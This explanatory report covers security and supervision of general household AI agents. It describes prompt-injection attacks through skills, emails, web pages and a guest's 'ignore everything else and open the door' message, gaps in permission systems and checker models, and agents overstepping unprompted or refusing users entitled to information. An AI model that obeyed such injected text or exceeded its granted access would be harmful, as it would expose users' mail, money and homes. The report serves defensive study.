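A malicious voice skill mostly had to ask the user for information, but a malicious agent skill can take over the agent and act through accounts the user is already logged in to, as Cyber Security News explains. If the agent can read the user's email, the skill's author can in effect read it too.

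Models do not reliably detect malicious instructions in a skill. When Pan and colleagues tested agents on a set of skills with planted instructions, the attacks succeeded 35.3% of the time when the instructions blended in with the skill's purpose and 36.7% when they were obvious. Their system of permissions for skills reduced these rates to 20.7% and 18.0%, but used about 25% more tokens.

These marketplace counts come from OpenClaw, which attracts enthusiasts who are willing to install software from strangers. They are weak evidence of the risk to someone who uses Muse or Dots with the connections its maker provides. That user can avoid most of this problem by not installing packages from unknown authors, but can't avoid receiving email, which can also carry attacks.

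### How often injections succeed now

Most tests of prompt injection use a method popularised by AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark. Testers give an agent an ordinary task, plant an attack in something it will read, and count how often it does what the attacker wants. Results vary with the strength of the attack and the number of attempts, so scores from different tests are hard to compare.

The best evidence that generality matters comes from comparing one model in two settings. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed when it worked in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. An attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with added safeguards. The two settings differ in more than breadth, but the gap is very large. A plausible reason, given by Anthropic,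 is that an attacker can exploit a browser agent's ability to open addresses, fill in forms, click buttons and download files.

Attackers succeed more often when they can try repeatedly. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a strong attack in a test by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts were independent, the rates for ten and 100 attempts would be about 38% and 99%, so some situations must be much easier to exploit than others.

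Newer models resist prompt injection much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, in 129 browser scenarios. VentureBeat had reported that attackers hijacked the browser agent of the previous version, Opus 4.8, 31% of the time before safeguards engaged. Safeguards outside the model can account for much of such a difference. Anthropic found that safeguards cut the success rate of browser attacks on Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. The success rate on Gray Swan's more general test, which gives the attacker 15 attempts, fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

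OpenAI's models have improved too. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts for Astra on a set of 1,810 Gray Swan attacks, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI planted improper instructions on a message board that the agent could find while browsing. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of runs and Astra in none.

The most relevant test for household use is one OpenAI ran on Dots before launch. Each of 100 simulated runs delivered 334 ordinary emails and 166 attack emails. The attacks were designed to make the dot reveal private information, forward mail or divert payments. An attacking model wrote them using detailed information about the dot's tools and the rules for when it must ask for approval. None of the 16,600 attack emails succeeded. In a second test, the attacking model could revise an email based on how the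 dot responded, and it failed in all 2,638 attempts.

These results are impressive, and today's assistants are not easy to hijack. But the attacking model was a version of GPT-Red, which OpenAI also uses to train its models to resist injection, so dots may do worse against an attacker with different methods. Human testers had more success at first. They found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and asked for approval, and OpenAI changed its rules in response. OpenAI says some known vulnerabilities remain, but it judged them acceptable because the attacks usually needed a lot of preparation, plus either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques.

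Companies also differ in how many injection results they publish. When VentureBeat compared their safety documents, Anthropic had published results for four kinds of use and OpenAI for one, while Google had published none for Gemini 3.

### What a low rate means over a year

Willison says that catching 95% of attacks, as some products claim to do, is "very much a failing grade" in web security. Suppose an assistant reads 10,000 messages and web pages a year, about 27 a day, and 1% of them contain an attack. The 1% is a guess, and probably too high for most people today. At that rate the assistant would face 100 attacks a year, and a product that caught 95% of them would miss five.

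| Share of attacks that succeed | Chance that at least one of 100 succeeds | Users affected among 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, for a filter that catches 95% | 99.4% | 9.9 million |
| 0.21%, Astra's average in OpenAI's automated test | 19% | 1.9 million |
| 0.018%, the most that is consistent with the Dots email test | 1.8% | 180,000 |
| 0% | 0% | None |

The third row is there because no successes in 16,600 attempts does not prove that the rate is zero. By a standard rule of thumb, the true rate could be as high as 3 divided by the number of attempts, at 95% confidence, or about one in 5,500 here. It could also be much lower.

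An individual might reasonably accept a risk of at most 1.8% a year, especially if most successful attacks did little harm. But the company has to consider all its users, and if it has 10 million, even the third row would mean about 500 successful attacks a day.

The table treats attacks as independent, so it could overstate or understate the risk. Some situations are much easier to exploit than others, so a model that has resisted 50 attacks may well resist the next 50, and the chance of a successful attack on a typical user would be lower than the table suggests. But millions of people use the same model, and an attacker who finds a message that works can send it to all of them on the same day, before the company can respond. A low average rate may therefore mean long periods without trouble and an occasional day when attacks succeed against very many users.

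Opinion has shifted on whether training can remove the remaining risk. In December 2025, OpenAI said that some attacks on AI browsers would likely persist (Fortune, 2025). Seven months later, The Decoder suggested, based on the results for Opus 5, that the problem in browsers might be solved. The trend is encouraging, but an attacker only has to find one method that the tests did not include.

A fair comparison should also count the attacks an agent prevents. People without an agent already fall for fraudulent invoices and fake bank messages. In the traces OpenAI inspected, dots commonly flagged suspicious requests, avoided risky actions and told the user. Someone who tends to trust scam messages could be safer with a good agent reading them first, even if the agent is occasionally fooled.

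The harm a successful attack can do depends on what the agent can do when it reads the malicious message. A dot has only read-only tools during research it started itself, so an attacker who fools it then still has to get any follow-up action past separate checks. If the user has told the agent to handle the inbox without asking for approval, the same message could make it forward years of correspondence before anyone notices.

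## How can permissions stay narrow when tasks are open-ended?

An agent that misreads a request or is fooled by a malicious email can do only what its access allows. Security engineers therefore follow a rule called least privilege, which gives a program only the access its present task needs. This is easy with voice skills. The trip planner needs two cities and a date for every user, so its developer can list its permissions before anyone uses it. The access a general agent needs depends on the request, and often on what the agent finds while carrying it out. Most services don't grant access task by task, but to a whole account, which covers anything the user might ever ask for.

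Too little access is a problem as well. In *gpt agent is standing by*, a review of OpenAI's earlier ChatGPT agent, the main concern about access was that the agent had too little or lost it between sessions. Jaloza (2026), in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, describes the same dilemma with an agent that looks after cloud services at Microsoft. Human review made the agent safer but less independent, and permanent credentials did the reverse. Microsoft moved control from the model to the software around it, and most research on personal assistants has taken the same approach.

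### A birthday cake for Saturday

Suppose a parent tells an assistant, "Order a birthday cake for Saturday, under $60, delivered to the school." The errand needs very little access. The right-hand column below shows the access people typically grant when they connect their accounts and save a card.

| | What the cake needs | What an ordinary connection grants |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Saturday's entries | Every entry, past and future |
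| Email | Perhaps one message from the school | The whole mailbox, including bank letters and password resets |
| Addresses | The school's | The whole address book |
| Payment | One payment under $60 to one bakery | Any number of payments to any shop, up to the card's limit |
| Duration | Until the cake arrives | Until the user disconnects the account |

With a card limit of $5,000, the agent could spend more than 80 times the cake's budget. Access to the mailbox may be a bigger risk, because anyone who can read password-reset messages can often get into the user's other accounts.

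Nobody could have confidently filled in the middle column on Monday. Say the calendar shows a party in the school hall at two o'clock but gives no address. The agent searches the mailbox, finds the school's newsletter, and learns that the school bans nuts. An agent that could read only Saturday's calendar would have sent an almond cake or, without an address, no cake at all. Then the first bakery sells out, and the second charges $58 plus $6 for delivery.

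Each of these steps goes a little beyond the request. The parent would surely want the agent to read the newsletter and might well agree to $64, but "under $60" was a clear limit, so the agent should ask. A permission system for open-ended tasks has to distinguish steps that need approval from those that don't, without asking about every one.

### Account scopes and read-only access

The oldest method is the fixed account scope. The company that runs the mailbox or calendar defines a few levels of access, the user accepts one when connecting the account, and the company's servers reject any request outside it. This enforcement is strong because the wording of an email can't make the server accept a forbidden request. But the scope applies to the whole account rather than to one errand, so an agent allowed to send email in order to reschedule the plumber can still send email while it shops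 for a cake.

Permissions can be narrower if they separate reading from writing. In Meta's Muse, for example, a user can let the agent read email without letting it send any, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026).

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes an experiment at Google that gives an idea of how much such limits reduce the number of tasks an agent can complete. An agent attempted 20 tasks involving files and email on a Linux computer, such as removing duplicate files and emailing the user a list of them. With no restrictions, it completed an average of 14.0 tasks over five trials. It completed 12.2 when a fixed rule banned only deletion, and none when the rule banned every action that changed anything, because every task required the agent to write something.

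### Rules written for each task

If no fixed rule fits every errand, a language model could write new rules for each one. In Tsai and Bagdasarian's version, Conseca, a separate model writes a policy when the user makes a request. The policy lists the actions the agent may take and the conditions on each, with a reason in plain English. Ordinary software then checks every action against the policy. This kind of check, called a symbolic guardrail, blocks a forbidden action whatever the agent's own model decides.

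In one example, a user called Alice asks an agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy lets the agent send email only from Alice's account, only to addresses at her company, and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It forbids deletion, with the stated reason that the task does not involve deleting anything.

An attacker could try to influence the model that writes the policy, so Conseca gives that model only information the developer has decided to trust. In the experiment, this included the request, email addresses and categories, file names, the user's name and the time, but not the text of any email.

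With Conseca, the agent completed 12.0 of the 20 tasks, about the same as with the simple ban on deletion and two fewer than with no restrictions. The researchers also planted an email telling the agent to forward all messages about urgent security flaws to an employee. The unrestricted agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort the mail. With Conseca, the agent could forward them only when the user had asked it to carry out the tasks in urgent emails, in which case the user might have wanted them forwarded.

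Some of the lost tasks failed only because the policy blocked an unnecessary step, such as creating an empty file before writing to it, and the agent could not find another way. The agent ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now very old, and a current model would probably cope better. Tsai and Bagdasarian call the results preliminary.

A more lasting weakness is that Conseca writes its policy before the agent has read anything. It can't determine what to allow for a request like "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email", because the tasks are in the email. The cake example has a milder form of this problem. A policy written on Monday might allow the agent to search for messages from the school, but it couldn't specify the bakery or the delivery charge in advance.

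### Rules that change during the task

The Progent system (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets an agent's permission policy change as the agent learns more. A model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools. Progent checks every tool call against this policy and blocks any call that matches no rule. After a call, the model may propose a new policy based on what the agent has just read.

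Since that material may contain an attack, Progent checks the proposed policy P′ against the present policy P. It compares A(P′), the set of all tool calls the proposed policy allows, with A(P), the set the present policy allows. If A(P′) ⊆ A(P), the new policy allows nothing the old one forbade, so the change is a narrowing and takes effect at once. Otherwise it is an expansion and needs approval. A solver, a program that settles questions of formal logic, makes the comparison, so a persuasive email can't affect the result.

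Here is how this might work for the cake, assuming the agent has a proper ordering tool.

| What the agent learns | Proposed change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The parent's request | Allow reading Saturday's calendar, searching school emails, and one kind of payment under $60 | First policy |
| The school's address | Deliver only to that address | Narrowing, takes effect |
| A bakery has a suitable cake | Pay only that bakery | Narrowing, takes effect |
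| The bakery has sold out | Pay a different bakery | Expansion, needs approval |
| The new total is $64 | Raise the limit to $64 | Expansion, needs approval |
| Hidden text on a web page asks for the address book | Allow sending contacts to a stranger | Expansion, needs approval |

In the last three rows, the parent receives a request for more access. Progent guarantees that nobody can widen the agent's permissions silently, but the parent still has to refuse the bad requests. The rules also apply to one call at a time, so two separate $55 orders would each satisfy a $60 limit unless the model removed the rule allowing payment after the first.

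On AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% for an agent running on GPT-4o. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that the agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as without Progent, with at most a marginal loss on other models.

Most of this protection came from the first policy, which the model writes before it reads anything an attacker could have altered. That policy alone cut the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. The main tests assumed a careless user who approves every expansion, so the solver's check could not block anything. The 1.0% is therefore evidence that models write sensible rules, but it is little evidence about the formal guarantee. When a security-conscious person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

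Only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions. If a ten-step errand led to a change at every step, the user would see an approval request on fewer than two errands in three. That sounds bearable, but the AgentDojo tests let agents use non-sensitive read-only tools freely from the start, so a household that restricted reading as tightly as spending would get more requests. The 6% figure also doesn't measure how carefully people read such requests.

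Progent can't stop an attack that stays within the task, such as text on a bakery's page that persuades a shopping agent to pick its cake over a better one. Shi and colleagues removed two attacks of this kind from the benchmark, arguing that even a person couldn't detect them. Progent also doesn't check what the agent tells the user. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that manually written rules are prone to error, and that malicious text in a tool's output may lead the update mechanism to relax the rules by mistake.

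### Fixed labels and skill manifests

Some rules should hold whatever the task, such as a rule that no message from a guest can ever open the front door. Mandatory access control suits these rules because the people who run the system set them in advance and the agent cannot change them. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents in a system called SEAgent. Each agent, tool and database has fixed labels, and SEAgent tracks the path that information takes between them. A rule can then block a path, allow it, or make the system ask the user.

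In one experiment, researchers set up a smart-home agent that could read messages left by guests and open the front door. They then combined the owner's request to hear the messages with a guest's instruction to ignore everything else and open the door. The attack remained practical even against SecAlign, which trains the model to resist prompt injections.

SEAgent stopped every attack in the benchmarks, and agents using it completed about as many tasks as unprotected ones. But Ji and colleagues assume that an agent oversteps only when an attacker prompts it to. That assumption is doubtful for general agents, because no attacker prompted the false police tip or Claude's workarounds on government websites. Fixed labels can also be too coarse. If the mailbox is "private" and a bakery's website is "outside", a rule against sending private data outside would stop the agent from giving the bakery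 the school's address. The system would have to ask for permission, or someone would have to relax the rule for every address in the mailbox.

Agent skills need their own permissions because anyone can publish a skill. SkillGuard, a system by Pan, Sun and colleagues, roughly halved the success of attacks hidden in skills. Each skill comes with a manifest that lists what it may do, much like the permissions an Android app declares. SkillGuard blocks any action the manifest doesn't cover, or asks the user about it. If the user allows an action for the whole session, the original conditions still apply, so approving one file folder does not open the others.

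With the manifests in place, the share of legitimate tasks completed across three agents dropped from 87.1% to 80.6%. The whole drop came from OpenAI's Codex, which fell from 40 successes in 41 runs to 32, while Claude Code and Gemini CLI were unchanged. Pan and colleagues think the manifests sometimes left out a permission that the task needed.

SkillGuard fails when an attack uses permissions the skill legitimately has. In one test, a malicious instruction told the agent to forward every email in the inbox to an outside address. The skill was meant to send email, so its manifest allowed this. A list of approved recipients would have helped, and Pan and colleagues recommend finer limits of this sort. They wrote the manifests themselves, based on the safe versions of the skills. But in a real marketplace, whoever writes a malicious skill would also write its manifest, and could declare more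 permissions than the skill needs.

| Method | Who writes the rule | What enforces it | Measured cost to task success | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed account scope | The service's provider | The provider's servers | 14.0 to 12.2 of 20 tasks for a comparable ban on deletion | Stays the same for every errand |
| Read-only access | The provider, at the user's choice | The provider's servers or the assistant's software | 14.0 to 0 of 20 tasks, all of which needed changes | Leaves everything readable |
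| Contextual policy (Conseca) | A model that sees only trusted information | Software checking each action | 14.0 to 12.0 of 20 tasks | Can't foresee what an email will require |
| Changing policy (Progent) | A model, with approval for expansions | Software checking each tool call | Little or none | The user approves a bad expansion |
| Mandatory access control (SEAgent) | Whoever runs the system | Software tracking where information goes | Little or none | Labels are coarse, and agents may overstep unprompted |
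| Skill manifest (SkillGuard) | The skill's author | Software checking each action | 87.1% to 80.6% | Attacks reuse declared permissions |

The losses come from different tasks and models, so they do not rank the methods, but they suggest that tailoring rules to the task leads to much smaller losses than banning all changes. The methods can also work together. Progent accepts permanent rules that no task can override, so a household could forbid any payment above $200 and leave the rest to the policies written for each errand.

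### Muse and its gatekeeper

Meta built Muse on the assumption that an attacker may already have fooled the agent. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), by the Meta vice-president responsible, describes a separate virtual computer in the cloud for each user, divided into two parts. The agent runs in one part, called the runtime cell, along with the user's files and any programs it writes for itself. More sensitive services, including those that hold passwords and access keys, run outside the cell. An attacker with full control of the cell would not find the user's real credentials there or control the rest of the machine.

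Everything the agent sends to the outside world passes through a gatekeeper called Sentinel, which the agent can't override. SiliconANGLE reports that Sentinel looks for an existing policy that allows the action and prompts the user if it finds none. This is a good default for an open-ended agent like Muse, which can write its own connections to services that Meta never planned for and that nobody can have approved in advance.

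Much then depends on how broad the existing policies are. Matt Robb presumably created a broad one when he chose "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages. If so, Sentinel worked as designed when Muse sent his address to a buyer.

Muse restricts payments more tightly. The approval it needs at the checkout covers only that purchase, even if the user has already connected the shop and saved a card. Muse also supports Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe. One of Link's payment methods creates a virtual card that works only for the approved purchase and hides the real card number from the agent. An agent using this card couldn't pay for a second cake. However, none of these payment checks would stop it from buying a $58 cake with almonds. GeekRadar points out that a person still has to check the order, because the item can be wrong even when the price is right.

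Muse's approvals restrict what it does more than what it reads. Once a parent connects the mailbox for reading, Muse can read the bank letters as well as the newsletter. Isolation makes it harder for an attacker to extract them, but doesn't reduce what the agent can read.

Meta's employees had used Muse since early 2026, and for the first time gave a piece of software access to their inboxes and a command line and left it unattended. Sheasha says this "didn't always work out as planned" but doesn't say how often it failed. Meta also fixed problems that outside researchers found through a private reward programme, which it opened to everyone at launch. The programme pays up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects a single user, and up to $300,000 for other flaws.

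Meta employees also raised privacy concerns about an internal experiment in which human contractors handled Muse's phone calls, and the company then ended it, according to TechSpot. Someone who lets an agent phone a clinic would probably not expect a contractor to hear the details. An approval screen could easily merge two separate permissions, one to make a call and one to share its contents with another person.

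### What Dots and ChatGPT let a user restrict

OpenAI's clearest limit on dots is that they have only read-only tools for work the user didn't request, which the company calls "proactive research" (Reynar, 2026, *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*). Agents with the same restriction finished none of Google's 20 tasks, but the restriction causes very little trouble here because the user hasn't requested any changes. This is one of the few cases where a general agent's needs are known in advance. The restriction also doesn't depend on the model's judgement, since a dot can't call a tool it doesn't have.

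Users can adjust when ChatGPT asks for approval during work they have requested. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four settings for connected apps, although not every account or app has all of them. "Always ask" requires approval for both reading and making changes. "Allow read actions" lets ChatGPT read without approval. "Allow low-risk actions" also lets it take actions it classifies as minor without approval. "Allow all actions" removes the additional approval requests for anything the app supports. OpenAI does not offer this last setting as a standard account-wide default, but it may be available for individual apps.

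Actions that may need extra review include sending a message, editing or deleting a file, changing who can see something, buying things, and sharing financial or health information. ChatGPT may refuse such an action instead of asking. TechSpot reports that purchases by a dot always need approval and that users have to change passwords themselves.

None of the four settings refers to a particular day, address or sum of money. They control when the assistant asks for approval more than what an approval covers. With "Always ask", the assistant could interrupt the parent before checking the calendar, again before searching the mailbox, and again before ordering the cake. "Allow read actions" would leave only the order needing approval, but it would let the assistant read every message in the mailbox, because no setting limits it to the school's messages or ends its access on Saturday.

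A stricter setting changes how ChatGPT uses its access to an email or calendar account, but the provider's grant of access stays in place until the user disconnects the account. Users might wrongly assume that choosing the stricter setting also removes access.

### Websites that see only the user

These controls work best when an assistant reaches a service through a connection with named functions, but many bakeries have only a website. If a dot signs in to one with the user's stored password, it has whatever access the user has. The site usually can't distinguish an agent on a $60 errand from the user, so it can't hide past orders or block a change of address just for the agent.

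Task-specific rules also help less when an assistant works by clicking on a screen. This matters for Muse and Dots, which often work through a browser. Progent can check an order placed through a tool call that states the shop, address and total, but a click at a point on the screen contains none of these. Shi and colleagues say Progent does not yet cover agents that work this way, and suggest that future rules might limit clicks to certain applications or areas of the screen.

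Approval at checkout partly makes up for this, and a single-use card does more, because the payment company enforces the limit whatever happens in the browser. There is no equally simple safeguard for reading email. A separate component could search the mailbox and pass on only the school's address and the ban on nuts, but that component would then need the mailbox access instead.

Households can narrow some permissions themselves by connecting accounts that hold less. A parent could have the school and the shops write to a second email address, keep family events in a separate calendar, and pay with a prepaid card that holds $100. The agent would then have nearly everything it needs for the cake, without access to the bank's emails. ChatGPT can apply different settings to two accounts in the same app, so a parent could keep the main mailbox on "Always ask" or leave it unconnected. Separate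 accounts take some upkeep, and the agent would miss a warning that the school sent to the old address.

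## Who can supervise an assistant in a shared home?

Tight permissions limit what an assistant can do, but someone still has to notice when it does the wrong thing within those limits. This is easy with a narrow command. If someone asks for the kitchen light and the hall light comes on, they can see the mistake and correct it.

A background task is harder to judge by its result. When an agent reports that the plumber is coming on Thursday, the user sees one sentence after perhaps a dozen tool calls. That sentence can be true even if the agent also sent the plumbing firm a bank letter. On one of the safety scores in *HAS-Bench* (2026), a test of people and agents working together, a run fails if the agent took any unsafe action, even if everything was in order by the end.

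### Five ways to check a long task

| Form of supervision | When it happens | What it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each step | Before every action | A few serious actions | People stop reading the requests |
| Approving a plan | Before the work starts | Errands with predictable steps | The agent may learn something that changes the plan |
| Reviewing a log | After the work | Finding out what went wrong | The harm has already happened |
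| Undo | After someone notices a mistake | Calendar entries, archived email, lights | Can't take back a message or an address |
| A second model | Before every action, without the user | Long unattended tasks | Misses some bad actions and blocks some good ones |

Even a user who approves every step can let a harmful one through, because it may look harmless by itself. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the user has no obvious reason to refuse.

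The researchers tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, who each made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. Volunteers who saw only a short description approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Showing the exact details of the action reduced this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instruction and a full log reduced it to 32.5%. The fourth screen summarized the combined effect of the facts in the log in one statement, and volunteers who used it approved 24.2%, though the drop from 32.5% could be due to chance. They took a median of 33 seconds, compared with 16 for the short description, and approved slightly fewer of the legitimate requests.

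Watching the agent work has mixed effects. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised an agent on a screen were less likely to fall for manipulative web designs in 14 of 16 tasks, but they focused on the agent's chosen path and noticed less of the rest of the page. Some programmers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) skipped the reasoning their agents displayed because there was too much of it. One said that following it closely meant becoming "more of a maintainer of AI" than someone who benefits from it.

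### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* defines "approval fatigue" as people approving so many requests that they stop paying close attention. The problem is older than AI agents. Hossain and colleagues cite research from 2010 to 2013 that found few people read or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app, and that people tended to accept consent dialogs that resembled familiar ones.

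Most of the data on agents come from programmers, not households. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of these requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so the approval rate doesn't by itself show that users supervise poorly. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do object when there is something substantial to read.

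Many programmers stop approving individual steps as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises steadily with use, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The change may be partly justified, since experienced users have had time to learn what the agent does well. Anthropic's study, reposted as The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), adds that manual approval is the default, so some of the rise may come from people changing the setting to suit their preferences.

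Anthropic tested how carefully people read the requests by hiring 1,053 testers for a coding study and replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They had no projects of their own at risk, so they may have been more careless than someone protecting real files. Those who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

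*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found a similar change in real work, among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code for public software projects. The reviewers approved 27.9% of the code in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Their approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so they had not become more lenient in general. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals, but the drop in comments suggests that people were also checking less.

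### A simulated day for people outside software

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides the best evidence about ordinary consumers. Yan studied 113 Americans who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The day's goals required 11 of these, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

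| Design | Requests each person saw | Unrequested actions blocked | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| A model approves some and refers the rest to the user | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| The user sets four rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds, including setting the rules |

Setting rules in advance gave the weakest protection, mainly because people rarely used the rules to decide anything. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about an unrequested action, people approved it two-thirds of the time.

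The model in the second design referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, along with three that the task required. People then approved the unrequested actions 46% of the time. A model with the power to block would have stopped all ten, including the three the task required. Some of the unrequested actions may also have been welcome, since 84% of people approved one of them, a call to the airport to confirm the flight.

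No real money or messages were at stake, and a session of about 11 minutes can't show what people do after six months. Still, it is discouraging that people who had just seen the day's goals approved so many actions outside them.

### Letting a second model check

Anthropic has moved most of the checking to a second model, which lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones. In the experiment with paid testers, this model blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped six that the model had allowed, so combining the two would have raised the total only to 943.

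Anthropic was testing its own product, and these were clearly dangerous coding commands. The checker still missed 7% of the deliberately difficult attacks designed by the safety company Apollo Research, even after improvements. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that the checker would become the default in most Claude apps for several subscription plans, so it now matters to people who don't write code. A checker can probably detect a command that deletes a database more easily than a message that reveals a surprise party. It also needs information about the household's wishes, which may not be written down.

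### Thirty-nine requests before bedtime

Suppose a household's assistant asks before every write action, meaning anything that sends or changes something. An ordinary day might include the following.

| Errand | Write actions | Easy to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the plumber and tell a partner | Email to the firm, calendar change, message to the partner | 1 of 3 |
| Order a birthday cake | The order, a calendar entry for the delivery | 1 of 2 |
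| Clear the morning's email | 12 messages archived, 2 replies sent | 12 of 14 |
| Run the house | 20 commands for lights, heating and music | 20 of 20 |
| Total | 39 | 34 |

Yan's participants spent just under eight seconds on each request when they had to approve everything. At that speed, 39 requests a day would take about five minutes, which is bearable. But the household would get more than 14,000 requests a year. Nearly all would be harmless, and half would be for something a person had just asked for aloud.

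If the assistant asked only about actions that are hard to undo, it would make five requests a day, or about 1,800 a year. Muse's approvals for purchases and emails work roughly this way. If one in a hundred of those requests were a mistake, which is a guess, there would be about 18 bad requests a year. Someone as careful as Yan's participants who had to approve every action would catch about 11 of them, and someone as inattentive as Anthropic's testers after 50 requests would catch about one.

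Asking less often doesn't guarantee that people will read more carefully. In Yan's study, the two groups that saw fewer requests also blocked less. A short list of serious requests is probably still the better design, because frequent requests train people to press "yes". But the assistant should also state plainly what will happen, so that the user has something specific to object to. For example, it should ask "Send the plumber your address and agree to £90?" instead of "Allow message?"

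### One account, several people

In a shared home, the person who approves an assistant's action is often not the person it affects, though these studies assume they are the same. A parent can approve a message about a teenager's clinic appointment, and one partner can connect the assistant to a mailbox full of the other's letters.

Household accounts already give some people more control than others. Amazon advises families to pick one primary account for Alexa+ and register all shared devices under it. The account owner can invite other adults, who get their own profiles and can manage smart-home devices and voice purchasing, according to Amazon's *About Sharing Your Alexa Experience in the Alexa App*. The account also stores voice recordings, including those made when the speaker mistakenly detected its wake word. Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* says users can review and delete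 their account's recordings, so an account holder may be able to hear what somebody else said.

Voice recognition helps a little. According to Amazon's *What Is Alexa Voice ID?*, Alexa can restrict purchases to household members whose voices it recognises, which would stop a visiting six-year-old from ordering a dollhouse. Adults can also set up voice profiles for children. But voice recognition only identifies the speaker, and doesn't determine what that person may ask for or whether the request affects someone else in the room.

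Guests are especially hard to supervise because they usually have no voice profile. One setting in Google's *Filter Gemini for Home voice assistant responses* filters answers only for children whose voices the system recognises, so a visiting child hears unfiltered answers. A stricter setting covers everyone without a voice profile. In *Set up and manage Voice Match for your home or devices*, Google advises homes with more than six members to give priority to people who need specific controls, such as children or guests. Google also allows "personal results", answers that draw on a user's own information, without voice recognition (*Allow personal results on your speakers & displays* gives the steps). A guest could then presumably hear them too.

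Narrow assistants had all these problems too, but generality makes them worse because one question can now draw on much more information. With a paid plan and suitable cameras, people can ask Gemini for Home what happened in the house and hear a spoken summary. Google says household managers can limit this feature to recognised voices or open it to guests and children. In May 2026 Android Authority reported that Gemini had begun using saved household details to answer such questions, so that it could interpret phrases like "the nanny" or "my wife's car". A parent might reasonably want to ask whether the nanny collected the children, but the nanny, who has no account, may not know that such questions are possible.

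Conflicting requests are another problem. A classic smart speaker usually follows the last command about the thermostat, and the family argues about it in person. An agent that manages a shared calendar has to choose whose request to follow, perhaps while no one is watching. One man interviewed for *Plural Voices, Single Agent* (2025) complained that when everyone spoke at once, the assistant "always answers my wife first".

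*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on this kind of problem in simulated offices. Most followed instructions less accurately when users disagreed. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy, for example, fell from 94.2% to 86.8%. Privacy also weakened in longer conversations. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score dropped from 99.7 to 91.1 over ten rounds. Some models protected secrets by being unhelpful. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for helping people who were entitled to the information.

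Yang and colleagues favour authorisation checks outside the model. An office can base those checks on rank, but a home has no clear ranking for most questions. Few families would want a parent to overrule a 17-year-old on everything in her calendar, or a daughter to overrule her father because she set up his speaker.

That last case is common in care for older relatives. An agent could help someone live alone for longer by noticing a missed prescription or an odd payment, which a timer skill can't do. But the relative may want less help than the family wants them to have. An older participant in *Plural Voices, Single Agent* said, "I want reminders, but still want to do things myself". An assistant could respect that by reminding him about the electricity bill and leaving him to pay it. It could also tell him what it reports to his daughter and let him turn the reports off.

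### When the account holder is the danger

Approval gives no protection when the person approving is the one causing the harm. A controlling partner who owns the account will approve every request to track the other person, and a permission system that works perfectly will allow it. Connected homes made some of this possible long before language models, since anyone with the right login could watch a camera, change the heating or lock a door remotely.

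A general agent mainly reduces the effort of monitoring a partner. Someone who wanted to know when a partner left the house and who visited used to have to look through hours of footage, but may now be able to ask the agent. An agent connected to a shared mailbox, calendar and camera could also combine details that reveal little on their own, and repeat the search every evening without being asked again.

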